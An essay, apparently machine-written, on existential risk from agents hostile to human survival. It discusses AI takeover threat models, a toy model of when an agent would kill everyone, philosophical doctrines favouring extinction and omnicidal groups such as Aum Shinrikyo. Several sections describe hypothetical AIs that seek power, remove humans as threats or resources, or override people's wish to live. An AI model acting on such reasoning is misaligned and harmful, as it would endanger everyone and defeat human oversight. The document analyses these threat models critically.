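# Existential risk from agents whose values are hostile to human survival

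## What makes an agent's values hostile to human survival

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2002, though Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, dates the concept to the end of the Second World War, when self-annihilation first became a real possibility. Most research on such risks has dealt with the means of destruction, such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence. Fewer studies examine who would want to cause such a catastrophe, and whether one could happen without anyone wanting it.

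Writers disagree about what counts as an existential risk. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, includes any irreversible state of severe deprivation, even one that people survive. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, would reserve the term for extinction, because that is what people arguing about AI mostly have in mind. The wider sense suits a study of values better, since a ruler can want permanent tyranny without wanting humanity dead. Omnicide is a narrower term that means the killing of all, or almost all, human beings. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, use it this way and exclude extinction through falling birth rates because it involves no killing.

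Torres defines an agent as anything that can choose its own actions, whatever it is made of. A person is an agent, and a cult, a government or an AI system might be one too. A final value is something an agent wants for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. Most people want freedom from pain for its own sake, but want money for what it buys. An agential risk is the danger of a catastrophe that depends on both an agent willing to cause it and the technology that would allow it.

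### Catastrophe without malfunction

A system malfunctions when it fails to do what its makers built it to do or its users told it to do. Instrument failures and misread data have brought the world close to nuclear war, and the 2009 swine flu outbreak may have begun with a laboratory mistake. Torres classifies both as error. Someone who releases the same virus on purpose commits what Torres calls terror, because the release works as planned and the person judges its success by the deaths it causes.

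Error may well be a greater danger than malice. Torres imagines 500 people who each hold a button that would destroy civilisation, each with a 1 percent chance per decade of pressing it by accident. The chance that at least one of them does so in a decade is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99 percent. But accidents and attacks call for different remedies, because a more reliable button prevents accidents but also helps anyone who means to press it.

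According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and places loss of control among the malfunctions. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers or users did not want it to have, so it makes sense for a developer to see it as a faulty product. But the same system may be working perfectly by the standard of its own goals, because it predicts well, plans well and gets what it is after.

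Because the question is about values, an agent's own aims must be the standard for judging whether it has malfunctioned. A misaligned AI that competently pursues a lethal goal has not malfunctioned by that standard, and neither has an intent-aligned AI (one that tries to do what its operator wants) whose operator wants a massacre. A medical chatbot that gives the wrong dose has malfunctioned by any standard.

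### How values bear on human survival

An agent has opposed values if it counts the absence of human beings as a gain, either in itself or for what it brings about. Wanting people dead for the sake of some other goal is probably more common, and that goal can look respectable. In one of their scenarios, Critch and Tsimerman imagine omnicidal groups that want justice for past genocides or environmental harm, others that want a fresh start in which AI replaces a flawed humanity, and others that want to end suffering. Torres adds a superintelligence convinced that God wants it to purify Earth of people. None of these agents needs to hate anyone. They would lose their reason to kill if they were convinced that killing wouldn't achieve their goal, but that argument wouldn't move an agent that values human death as an end in itself.

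Critch and Tsimerman also list as a motive the sense of power that some would get from killing everyone. This is close to spite, which is a final preference, at least under some conditions, for frustrating what others want. A spiteful agent kills people because they want to live. If it could frustrate them more by keeping them alive and miserable, it would do that instead, so spite can lead to an existential catastrophe in which nobody dies.

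An agent with indifferent values gives human survival no weight either way. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) describes an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, a goal that has nothing to do with people. Such an agent is dangerous because people occupy land, use energy and are made of matter that it could use for its own goal.

An agent's values can also be weakly favourable, giving human survival some positive weight but less than other things. *But why would the AI kill us* makes a fair comparison with horses after the invention of the car. Their numbers fell steeply once they lost their economic use, and the remaining ones exist because some people like horses.

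### Willing agents and dangerous tools

Neither hostile values nor weapons cause harm by themselves. Torres illustrates this with two imaginary worlds. In the first, almost every citizen has access to many kinds of weapon powerful enough to destroy the world. In the second, there is only one such weapon, and a quarter of the population has access to it. If peaceniks inhabit the first world and psychopaths the second, the first is safer, even though the second would seem safer to someone who considered only the number of weapons.

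Torres calls the combination of an agent and a tool an agent-tool coupling. The agent's values affect which tool they choose. Someone who wants to end all suffering has reason to avoid a weapon that would leave survivors in misery, while someone who only wants to bring down industrial civilisation has reason to avoid one that would kill everybody.

Torres points out that to cause extinction on purpose, a person must want every other human dead and also place little value on surviving the event. Most states and political terrorists meet neither condition because their aims require living people. The Irish Republican Army, for example, could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity. An AI system would not have to be suicidal if it could maintain its own power supply and repairs after humans were gone, so Torres's conditions are reassuring only about human agents.

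Critch and Tsimerman classify omnicides involving AI by who, if anyone, intended to kill. Their decision tree first separates unintentional omnicides from intentional ones. An intentional case can fit more than one class, so it goes under the first that fits in this order: states, other institutions, individuals, AI systems. If terrorists release an AI that has murderous aims of its own, the case counts under individuals.

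In the tree, omnicide counts as intentional even if the agent intended to kill only some people. Critch and Tsimerman compare this with the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which someone who sets out to murder one person and kills a crowd in the process has committed mass murder. In their scenario for states, governments program "red lines" into drone fleets, one automated response triggers the next, and the war kills almost everyone. In their scenario for institutions, a robotics company fighting several governments releases pathogens and holds back a vaccine as a bargaining chip, but the bargaining fails. Both scenarios count as intentional omnicide, although neither the governments nor the company wanted to wipe out humanity.

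The tree's unintentional branch includes a story in which robots come to dominate the economy, solar panels displace farmland, and most of the remaining people starve. The starvation results from indifference to human survival, not from a plan to kill humanity. The tree is a good guide to who meant harm but a poor guide to whose values were incompatible with human survival, because an agent can have the intent or the values without the other.

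### A small model

Let r be the resources an agent would gain by killing everyone, c the cost of doing it, and w the weight the agent puts on human survival, all in the same units. The agent kills when

r − c > w.

The cost c includes the risk of losing the fight, the damage done during it, and the loss of the work and trade that living people would have supplied. If the killer is human, it usually also includes the killer's own life.

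| r | c | r − c | w | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | −3 | 0 (indifferent) | leaves people alone |
| 5 | 8 | −3 | −4 (opposed) | kills |
| 5 | 10 | −5 | −4 (opposed) | leaves people alone |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 (indifferent) | kills |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 (weakly favourable) | kills |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 4 (more favourable) | leaves people alone |

With r = 5 and c = 8, killing everyone loses 3 units, and an indifferent agent has no reason to do it. The opposed agent attacks anyway, because the deaths are worth 4 units to it. Deterrence can still work on that agent: raise the cost to 10 and it holds back. Once r exceeds c, indifference is enough, and a small positive weight may not save anyone. (Spite fits the formula less well, because w then moves with whatever people happen to want.)

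The indifferent agent has the same values in the first and fourth rows, and only its incentives differ. Bostrom describes such a switch in an agent that wants only to calculate digits of pi. It cooperates with people as long as cooperation yields more digits, and turns on them when it expects more digits from their destruction. Years of peaceful conduct by an agent like that would be evidence about r and c, but very little evidence about w.

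*But why would the AI kill us* argues that r would exceed c for a very capable AI. An agent can take the energy in the biosphere as well as the far greater energy in the sun, so all that matters is whether extracting the biosphere's energy yields more than it uses. Killing everyone would also remove a possible rival, since humans who had built one superintelligence could build another.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* accepts that AIs with no motive to spare people would kill them, and then considers how small a motive would be enough to prevent this. Keeping people alive while an AI expands its industry would probably delay the expansion by less than a month. The AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. In the model, r − c is then tiny compared with everything the agent could eventually own, so a tiny w outweighs it.

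Redwood Research lists exceptions. The AI might be too impatient to accept a month's delay, it might be racing other AIs and unable to accept any handicap, or it might never get round to so small a priority. Where mass killing helps an AI to seize or keep power, r is large and slight benevolence won't protect humans. The post gives a rough guess of a 25 percent chance of extinction if misaligned AIs take over, with about 15 points from industrial expansion and about 4 from an active wish to kill. If these guesses are right, most of the danger comes from AIs caring too little about humans to spare them.

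*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI that cared slightly about humans might not want to keep them as they are. It points out that people who love nature might still remove the parasites that cause agony, if they could. An AI that liked having humans around might likewise alter them, or digitise their brains and keep those instead.

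Part of this disagreement is about the standard, since Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask whether people would flourish, while Redwood Research asks whether they would survive. The difference in standards doesn't explain all of it, because Redwood Research counts altering someone beyond recognition without consent as death. The two sides still disagree about how likely it is that a preference learned in training would be about actual people as they are, and would remain so.

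### Intelligence, goals and resources

Two theses from Bostrom's paper bear on what r and w would be for an artificial agent. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. The thesis depends heavily on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He may be irrational, but he could still plan superbly. If the thesis is right, intelligence alone does not guarantee a positive w. But the thesis gives no probabilities, and Bostrom notes that a logically possible combination may be hard to build in practice.

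Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, objects that the thesis does not apply to large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge when they learn from human writing. They also need those values to pick out what is relevant. Without them, any intelligence would run into the frame problem, in which there are too many possibilities for any computer to search.

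This is a good reason to doubt that a language model's values would be a random draw from all possible values. It is a weaker reason to expect those values to be safe, because human writing includes the thoughts of people who wanted humanity gone, and an agent can be good at judging what is relevant and still want to kill people.

Bostrom argues that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. These goals include staying in existence, keeping final goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi, for example, wants computers, and matter and energy to build and run them. It also has reason to remove anyone who might switch it off. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that human beings might be threats and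 are certainly physical resources.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) grants that power is useful but denies that catastrophe follows. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The argument for existential catastrophe must show that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. In the model's terms, we can't conclude this from a large r without also knowing c and w.

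Thorstad is right about the logic, but how reassuring this is depends on whether artificial agents would have scruples about using harmful means to reach their goals, and the evidence for that is thinner. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. Its answer is evidence that it knows what people value, but much weaker evidence about what a far more powerful system would do with a great deal to gain.

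*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), a formal analysis, takes a position between Bostrom's and Thorstad's. It concludes that the idea of power as a convergent goal has some truth in it, but may be of limited use for predicting what an agent will do. The idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, and c is likely to be lowest for those same agents.

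## Moral doctrines on which ending humanity would be right

Some people think it would be morally better if there were no humans, because life contains too much suffering or because people do too much damage to other living things. In the small model above, w is negative for these people. Philosophers test such views with imaginary cases in which the killer would lose nothing by killing everyone, so that the choice depends only on values.

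### The benevolent world-exploder

Negative utilitarianism is the family of views on which reducing suffering is the only moral aim or takes priority over producing happiness. The philosopher Karl Popper had proposed replacing the aim of the greatest happiness with that of the least avoidable suffering. R. N. Smart, in *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), replied with the case of a ruler who controls a weapon that can kill the whole human race in an instant, without pain. Spelled out, the argument has seven steps:

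1. The right act is the one that leaves the least suffering.
2. The ruler can kill everyone at once and painlessly.
3. If people live on, they will suffer at least a little before they die naturally.
4. Using the weapon has no side effects that cause as much suffering as it prevents.
5. So the ruler has a duty to use it.
6. But using it would be wicked.
7. So the right act is not always the one that leaves the least suffering.

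Step 3 is true if there is even one future toothache, so hardly anyone could deny it. Smart takes step 4 for granted, and most practical objections are to this step. Step 6 appeals to a conviction that Smart expects readers to share, though a utilitarian can support it by pointing to the happiness that the weapon would destroy. According to Simon Knutsson (2019), the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had raised the same objection to his own theory in 1955.

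Smart concedes that the example does not quite work against Popper, who held two other principles besides the one about suffering, that we should tolerate the tolerant and allow no tyranny. A ruler who blows up the world is presumably a tyrant. Smart answers that we oppose even kindly tyrants because tyranny leads to misery in the long run, which cannot happen if everyone is dead. He adds that even if the two principles did not depend on the one about suffering, anyone serious about suffering should let it override them. This second reply is weak, because someone with three basic principles has no reason to give the same one priority in every conflict. The objection works against people who make suffering their sole or supreme concern.

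It hits some versions of the view harder than others. Let S be the suffering and H the happiness in the future if humanity survives, and assume that nothing feels anything if it doesn't. On the strict version, only suffering counts, and the ruler should use the weapon whenever S > 0. A lexical version ranks outcomes by suffering first and turns to other values only to break ties. Knutsson cites a theory of this kind by the philosopher Clark Wolf. It also tells the ruler to use the weapon whenever S > 0, but it would protect a happy world with no suffering at all, while the strict version would permit its painless destruction. (Some lexical views give priority only to extreme suffering, so a future of mere toothaches would be safe.)

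The weak version counts both happiness (H) and suffering (S) but multiplies suffering by a number k greater than 1. The ruler should use the weapon only if kS > H. If S = 10 and H = 50, the ruler should spare humanity when k = 3, because 30 is less than 50, but use the weapon when k = 6, because 60 is more than 50. Traditional utilitarianism sets k at 1, and it too would favour using the weapon if the future held more suffering than happiness.

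### Replies to the objection

Knutsson accepts that negative utilitarianism has this implication, but replies that its main rival, traditional utilitarianism, has one that is just as bad. Under traditional utilitarianism, the right act is the one that results in the greatest total of happiness minus suffering. Someone who could painlessly kill everyone and replace them with slightly happier beings would therefore have to do it, even if the victims lived in a paradise. Dale Jamieson described this "replacement argument" in 1984, and Knutsson complains that philosophers have barely mentioned it since, although they still cite Smart's argument against negative utilitarianism.

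In some cases, only the traditional utilitarian should kill. Suppose that the existing population's future would contain 60 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and that the replacements' future would contain 200 and 100. Subtracting suffering from happiness gives totals of 50 and 100, so a traditional utilitarian should kill the existing population and replace it. A negative utilitarian should refuse, because suffering would rise tenfold. The utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö has written favorably of humanity stepping down for happier artificial beings, which is a form of successionism (the view that replacement by AI would be acceptable or good). As far as Knutsson knows, Tännsjö has not written favorably of killing everyone to make room for them.

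Critics can answer that negative utilitarianism recommends extinction in many more situations, including near-utopias whose inhabitants all want to carry on. Knutsson objects that nobody has said how to count possible situations. He adds that killing to prevent something bad, as when someone puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots an attacker, is generally easier to accept than killing to create something good. But the animal benefits from its death and the attacker is a threat. Neither is true of most of the ruler's victims, so the examples do little to justify killing them.

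Much of the disagreement is about whether happiness exists in the sense utilitarians need, as experience that is better than neutral. Knutsson denies that it does, and reports feeling mainly relief at life's high points. If no one has such experiences, the weapon destroys nothing of positive value. Most people would describe their experience differently, and Knutsson admits having little more to say to them.

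Even if the comparison with traditional utilitarianism succeeds, it doesn't help against someone who rejects both theories. The simplest way to rule out the world-exploder's act is to give people a right not to be killed. A person can then believe that only suffering makes the world worse and still refuse to kill people to reduce it. This means giving up step 1, since respecting the right will sometimes leave more suffering in the world.

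Other replies, several of which Knutsson lists, accept step 1 but deny that ending humanity would reduce suffering in practice. If only humans died, there would be more room for wild animals, many of which starve or die young, and nobody left to help them. If all sentient life died, it could evolve again. People with different values also have strong tactical reasons to compromise, since each can then secure what matters most to them. On some theories of rational choice, a person should also treat their own decision as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will do. Deciding to override everyone else's wishes would then be evidence that those agents will override one's own.

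A failed attempt to end humanity could be worse than no attempt. Knutsson thinks that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, and that an AI capable of killing everyone might go on to create vast numbers of new beings that suffer. Suppose that success would prevent 100 units of suffering and failure would add 1,000. With a 90 percent chance of success, the attempt prevents 90 units on average and adds 100, so even a strict negative utilitarian should not make it. However, a surviving humanity might itself spread suffering through space, which counts in favor of the attempt. None of these replies changes the verdict in Smart's case, where the weapon cannot fail.

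Some utilitarians say that people should train themselves never to consider such acts, because people who calculate about killing usually get it wrong. Knutsson finds this reply unsatisfactory for either kind of utilitarian, because the act would still be right if it had the best results, and by utilitarian standards it might even be better to have at least one president or dictator who was prepared to do it.

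### Why Benatar condemns birth but not killing

Anti-natalism is the view that it is wrong to have children. The South African philosopher David Benatar (2006), in *Better Never to Have Been*, argues that coming into existence is always a serious harm, and that it would be better if humanity died out because no new people were born. One of his two main arguments compares a person's existence with the same person never existing:

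| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | present: bad | absent: good |
| Pleasure | present: good | absent: not bad |

Never existing has an advantage in the first row because absent pain is better than present pain, but existing has no advantage in the second because nobody is there to miss the pleasure. Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm*, a 2012 reply to critics, explains that "good" and "not bad" are comparisons between the columns, meaning that absent pain is better than the pain would have been and absent pleasure is no worse than the pleasure would have been. If so, coming into existence harms a person regardless of how much pleasure and pain their life contains, even if it is blissful except for one pinprick.

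Benatar supports the table by saying that it best explains four judgements that many people share:

- We have a duty not to create miserable people, but no duty to create happy ones.
- It is odd to have a child for the child's own sake, but not odd to refrain because the child would suffer.
- We can regret creating a suffering child for that child's sake, but cannot regret a missing happy child for its sake.
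- We are sad about distant people who suffer, but not about the happy people who might have lived on an empty island.

Most philosophers reject Benatar's views, according to *Introduction* (Hallich and Hauskeller 2022), which opens a journal forum on anti-natalism. In *Benatar and Beyond*, Draper (2023) accepts the asymmetry but denies that it makes never existing better. Benatar's argument depends mostly on his claim that the absence of pleasure is "not bad" for someone who never exists. If "not bad" merely means neutral, then pleasure, which is good, is better than its absence, and existence has an advantage. Benatar needs the stronger claim that the absence of pleasure is no worse than its presence. Someone who shares his four judgements about pain and pleasure could still explain them differently, for instance by holding that we owe things only to people who will exist.

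The same cell keeps the argument from justifying killing. Absent pleasure is "not bad" only where it deprives nobody, and death deprives someone who already exists. Benatar adds that people who exist have an interest in continuing to exist, while people who never exist have no interest in starting, so a life can be worth continuing even if it was not worth starting. In *Grim news for an unoriginal position*, another reply to a critic, he denies having argued that everybody would be better off ceasing to exist. The extinction he favours comes about as people die and no one replaces them.

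### Pro-mortalism and efilism

Sullivan-Bissett (2022), in *Better to Return Whence We Came*, argues that Benatar must also accept pro-mortalism, which the paper defines as the view that it is better to cease to exist than to go on existing. Epicurus held that death is nothing to us, since we are gone when it arrives. If that is right, death deprives nobody, so the pleasures it prevents belong in the "not bad" cell, and the table favours not existing for the living as well.

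Benatar replies that very few people accept Epicurus's view, and that those who do face a problem whatever they think about birth, because they must say that murder does not harm its victim. Sullivan-Bissett answers that unpopularity is a poor objection from someone who thinks all births are harmful. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't show that Epicurus is right, and this argument from the table to pro-mortalism depends on his view.

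Sullivan-Bissett's other argument uses only Benatar's own claims. Benatar's second main argument for anti-natalism is that human lives are much worse than people think. If they are bad enough, death mostly spares people further misery. Benatar answers that someone can overrate a life that is still worth continuing, that much of the worst suffering may lie years ahead, and that a wish to live counts even when it is not fully rational. These answers make his position consistent, but the worse he says life is, the stronger they need to be.

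Neither route makes it permissible to kill other people. Sullivan-Bissett distinguishes the claim that it is better not to exist from any claim about how to bring that about, and distinguishes what is better from what morality requires. Simon Cushing, a philosopher Sullivan-Bissett cites, argues that a murderer violates the victim's right to decide even if death itself does not harm the victim.

Efilism (from "life" spelled backwards) drops the limit more completely. It grew out of the videos of an American YouTuber known as Inmendham. Efilists would like all sentient life to end, not just human life. They argue that humans are the only animals able to bring this about, so dying out quietly would abandon the other animals to endless suffering. Animals cannot consent and most people would refuse, so anyone who plans to end all sentient life has to consider preventing suffering more important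 than consent. Efilism has no official creed, and people who call themselves efilists disagree about using force. Benatar has called such plans hubris, given humanity's poor record of reducing suffering.

### Horstmann's call for annihilation

In 1983, during the nuclear arms race, the German writer Ulrich Horstmann published *Das Untier* ("The Monster"), whose title refers to the human being. He opens by declaring that behind the disarmament debates and peace marches, everyone secretly agrees that humanity must put an end to itself, "without pardon, without scruples and without survivors". He describes history as a series of massacres leading to a last one, which will stop people from passing suffering on to their descendants, and he regards a wasteland as the true Garden of Eden.

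Horstmann reaches this conclusion from what he calls the anthropofugal perspective, meaning a flight away from the human. He compares it to the view of an astronaut whose capsule circles the Earth in widening loops and will never return, and who looks back at the planet without hope or illusion. A thinker who takes this perspective suspends the sympathy people normally feel they owe their own species.

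The tone is close to satire, but Horstmann insists that the claims come from reason, if an eccentric kind. The reasoning has a gap, because suspending sympathy for humanity would remove a reason to care that its suffering should stop, as well as a reason to mourn it. Horstmann has to keep enough pity to want the pain to end, but not enough to mind the killing. Unlike negative utilitarianism, the anthropofugal perspective supplies no principle that would separate these two responses.

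Pessimism alone does not lead to this position. In *Aniquilación y extinción*, Gamez (2026) points out that Horstmann and two nineteenth-century German pessimists, Eduard von Hartmann and Philipp Mainländer, all judge life to be bad but reach very different views about how to escape it. Mainländer, for example, wanted people to stop having children. Critics often attribute one thinker's conclusion to another.

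### Ecological arguments

Hallich and Hauskeller distinguish anti-natalism based on compassion from anti-natalism based on ecology, which starts from the damage that each additional person does to the planet. To conclude from this that humanity should end, one must also hold that other species or ecosystems matter whether or not people are around to enjoy them, and that they would do better with no people than with fewer or more careful ones.

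The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement (VHEMT), founded by the American Les Knight, accepts both claims and asks people to voluntarily stop having children. Its members expect the biosphere to recover once the last humans have died naturally. Philosophers disagree about whether such an ending would be bad. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) holds that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves, and a free choice not to have children need not involve either. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime imaginable, because of the happiness it would prevent.

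Pentti Linkola, a Finnish fisherman and writer who died in 2020, welcomed the idea of disasters that would kill most people, and wanted a strict government to control the numbers and habits of the survivors. His ideal was a small human population living simply, so he did not want humanity to go extinct.

Torres reports that the Gaia Liberation Front calls humanity a cancer on the biosphere and urges one person or a small group to exterminate everyone. Its 1994 statement of purpose is subtitled "A Modest Proposal", after Jonathan Swift's satire about eating poor children. The allusion is a reason to doubt that everyone involved meant the statement literally, though a reader could still take it that way.

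Ecological and suffering-based extinctionists want different worlds after people are gone. Knight hopes for thriving wild nature, which efilists would see as a planet full of animals in pain. Knight has called efilism human hubris. A catastrophe that killed only humans would satisfy the Gaia Liberation Front but leave most of what efilists object to.

### A benevolent machine

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines a superintelligence that reaches an anti-natalist conclusion from human values. People acknowledge that it knows more than all of humanity and reasons better about ethics. It is altruistic and respects the values its makers gave it, so it has not malfunctioned.

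The machine knows that people want to maximise joy in all sentient beings. It discovers that biological creatures almost always have more bad experience than good, and that evolution has left them unable to see this. It also finds that suffering has an urgency that joy lacks, which people dimly recognise when they feel that helping someone in pain matters more than making a happy person happier. It infers that people's deeper value is to minimise suffering. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth. It decides to act on this conclusion out of benevolence, although people cannot accept it because of what Metzinger calls existence bias, a drive to go on living under almost any circumstances.

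Metzinger does not say what the machine does next. He notes that anti-natalists generally don't call for killing, and he imagines the machine gently trying to persuade people to end their history peacefully. He predicts that people would declare war on it. To justify killing everyone, the machine would have to decide that it need not respect a wish to live that comes from a bias.

Metzinger offers the scenario as a tool for thought, not a forecast, and says the premise about the balance of experience might be false. Perhaps the machine could make it false by changing human brains so that life became worth living. Gloor's *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment* objects that the verdict depends on how the makers told the machine to do ethics. If it learns values from what people choose, it will never discover an existence bias, because people choose to live. If it works out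 what people would want on reflection, the makers must pick one of many ways to resolve the conflicts in a human mind. Gloor also thinks the machine leaves out people's life goals, which may matter to them more than how they feel.

Gloor's objection is stronger because Metzinger himself holds that there are no moral facts. If there are none, the machine cannot have discovered that suffering matters most. It can only report what follows from human values, and many people who understand how much they will suffer still want to live. Calling that wish a bias assumes that they do not really value living. The thought experiment does show that a machine could be loyal to human values, under one reading of them, and reach a conclusion that nearly all humans would fight.

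### From "better not to exist" to killing

Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Most people who think the state would be an improvement still agree with everyone else that the process would be terrible if it involved killing. In their view, each death makes a catastrophe worse, and the improvement begins only once everyone is dead. An attempt that killed nearly everyone and then failed would therefore be about the worst outcome they could imagine.

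A simple sum shows what the step to killing requires. Let B be the good that would come from people's absence, L what the people killed would lose, and V the moral weight of killing them against their will. Someone who adds these up will think the killing right when

B > L + V.

If people simply have no children, nobody loses a life and nobody kills, so L and V are zero and ending humanity is right as long as B is above zero. Justifying killing requires a further premise that shrinks L and V or makes B enormous. Anyone who thinks the right not to be killed is absolute will never accept such a premise, however large B is.

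| Doctrine | Premise that permits killing | Defenders who accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict or lexical negative utilitarianism | Neither lost happiness nor a right to life can outweigh suffering | Consistent defenders must in Smart's case; Knutsson gives reasons against acting on it in practice |
| Weak negative utilitarianism | The future's suffering, suitably weighted, exceeds its happiness | Only those who expect so bad a future and recognise no right to life |
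| Benatar's anti-natalism | None | Benatar rejects killing |
| Pro-mortalism | Death costs its victim nothing, and killing the unwilling does not wrong them | Sullivan-Bissett defends neither as a reason to kill others |
| Efilism | Ending all suffering outweighs the refusal of the living | Some adherents, number unknown |
| Horstmann's pessimism | People owe their own species no loyalty, and its suffering must end | Horstmann, if taken literally |
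| Voluntary extinction | None | VHEMT asks only for childlessness |
| Linkola's ecology | Nature's good outweighs most human lives | Linkola, short of extinction |
| Gaia Liberation Front | Nature's good outweighs every human life | The group and a few other radicals |
| Metzinger's machine | A wish to live that comes from bias does not count | Metzinger does not endorse it |

Nobody seems to have surveyed the people who hold these doctrines. Torres's judgement that almost no advocates of extinction have called for omnicide is based on what they have published. That is good evidence about philosophers, who publish and defend their conclusions, but much weaker evidence about efilists, whose movement exists mostly in online videos and forums, and about people who keep such views to themselves.

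## People and groups that have wanted to end humanity

People who have wanted to destroy the world include the leader of a Japanese cult, a small group of environmentalists in 1970s Chicago, and a 25-year-old Californian who bombed a fertility clinic in 2025. Few were philosophers, and most wanted some people to survive. Their plans went far beyond what they could carry out.

### Motives and aims

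In 2016, Torres divided the agents who might cause an existential catastrophe on purpose into five types, mostly according to their motives. One is a superintelligent AI. The other four are human:

- Idiosyncratic actors have a private grievance, as some school shooters do.
- Ecoterrorists want to protect nature from people or from industry.
- Religious terrorists are most dangerous when they believe they are fighting the last battle of history.
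- Rogue states are more likely to impose a permanent tyranny than to kill everyone.

In a shorter article the same year, Torres added negative utilitarians.

People who attack out of a grudge can want very different things. Torres gives two American examples of idiosyncratic actors. In 1999, Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold set out to kill people at Columbine High School. They killed 13, and might have killed hundreds more if their propane bombs had exploded in the cafeteria. In 2004, after years in a zoning dispute with his town, a welder called Marvin Heemeyer armoured a bulldozer and knocked down one building after another. He seems to have wanted only to wreck property, and nobody died except Heemeyer, who shot himself.

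Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, later proposed a typology based on what agents are trying to achieve. It has four aims:

- killing a large part of the human population
- destroying civilisation
- setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war
- causing human extinction

Torres considers these aims largely independent of motive. One person can have several of them, but many dangerous people have only one as their ultimate goal.

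Only the last aim requires everyone to die. SERI's *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk*, a summary of the Stanford conference at which Torres spoke, notes that Hitler, Stalin and Mao were responsible for the largest mass killings in history, but none of them sought to end all human life. A threat to particular people may deter someone who wants those people to survive. The small model above describes such a person badly because it uses a single weight w for human survival, whereas they value a few people highly and the rest little or not at all.

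Torres's two 2016 articles describe the Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized parts of Syria and Iraq, in ways that seem hard to reconcile. One lists it among movements that have advocated something like omnicide, because its followers expected a final battle near the Syrian town of Dabiq. In the other, Torres argues that weapons of total destruction would interfere with its goal of Muslim control of the Middle East. Both accounts can be true because the group had an apocalyptic motive but sought a victory that its own side would survive to enjoy.

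### Why lone individuals are likelier than groups

In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) consider whether terrorists could destroy humanity or cause a global collapse of civilisation. They think at least a handful of the world's eight billion people almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. Some might be suicidally depressed and want everyone else to die too, some might have delusions that they must end the world, and some might have worked out a private belief system that leads them to this goal.

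Kallenborn and Ackerman argue that a group could cause an existential catastrophe much more easily than an individual could, but that in most cases all its members would need to share that aim. People often join ordinary terrorist groups out of family loyalty, love or a taste for excitement. Few would help end humanity for those reasons, so the group would need one of the few ideologies that could motivate them to do it.

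As a made-up example, suppose that one person in 100 million wants everyone dead, which would be about 80 people worldwide. If each knows 1,000 others, and the wish is scattered at random, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of knowing somebody who shares it. The chance that any of the 80 knows another is below 1 in 1,000.

The wish to end humanity is not spread randomly among people. Online forums help people with rare beliefs find each other, and an ideology can persuade people who didn't have the wish before. A leader could also hide the aim from the people doing the work. Kallenborn and Ackerman's argument is therefore a good reason to expect few groups working to end humanity, but it doesn't rule them out.

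They describe three ideologies that might motivate a group:

- Cathartic utopianism is the belief that a corrupt world must be destroyed to make way for a better one. It is dangerous when believers think they have to do the destroying themselves, and much less so when they are content to wait for God or aliens to do it.
- Extreme environmentalism is the belief that humanity, or at least civilisation, must go so that other living things can flourish.
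- Strong negative utilitarianism could lead people to end human life as an act of altruism, as in Smart's case of the benevolent world-exploder.

Cathartic utopians usually expect a chosen few to survive the cataclysm, although some accept that all physical life will end and trust that something immortal will remain. Heaven's Gate, an American group that Kallenborn and Ackerman put in this category, believed that the Earth was about to be "recycled". In March 1997, 39 of its members killed themselves to board a spacecraft that they thought was following a comet. They did not try to kill anyone else. Torres found no notable group that had wanted both to die and to kill everyone.

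How seriously to take the environmentalist examples depends partly on their tone. In 1989 an article in the *Earth First! Journal* called for research on a virus that would eliminate humans and spare every other species. The article gave humanity a crude mock-Latin name, which makes it hard to tell how much the writer was joking. Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no terrorist or other non-state actor that had explicitly adopted negative utilitarianism.

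### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began as a Japanese religious organisation that mixed Buddhist, Hindu and Christian beliefs. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, became absorbed in apocalyptic literature and came to believe that the cult had to set off the coming apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. The cult took the idea of Armageddon from Christianity and understood it as a third world war. Torres reports that the cult expected the survivors to be people with great karma and people under its protection.

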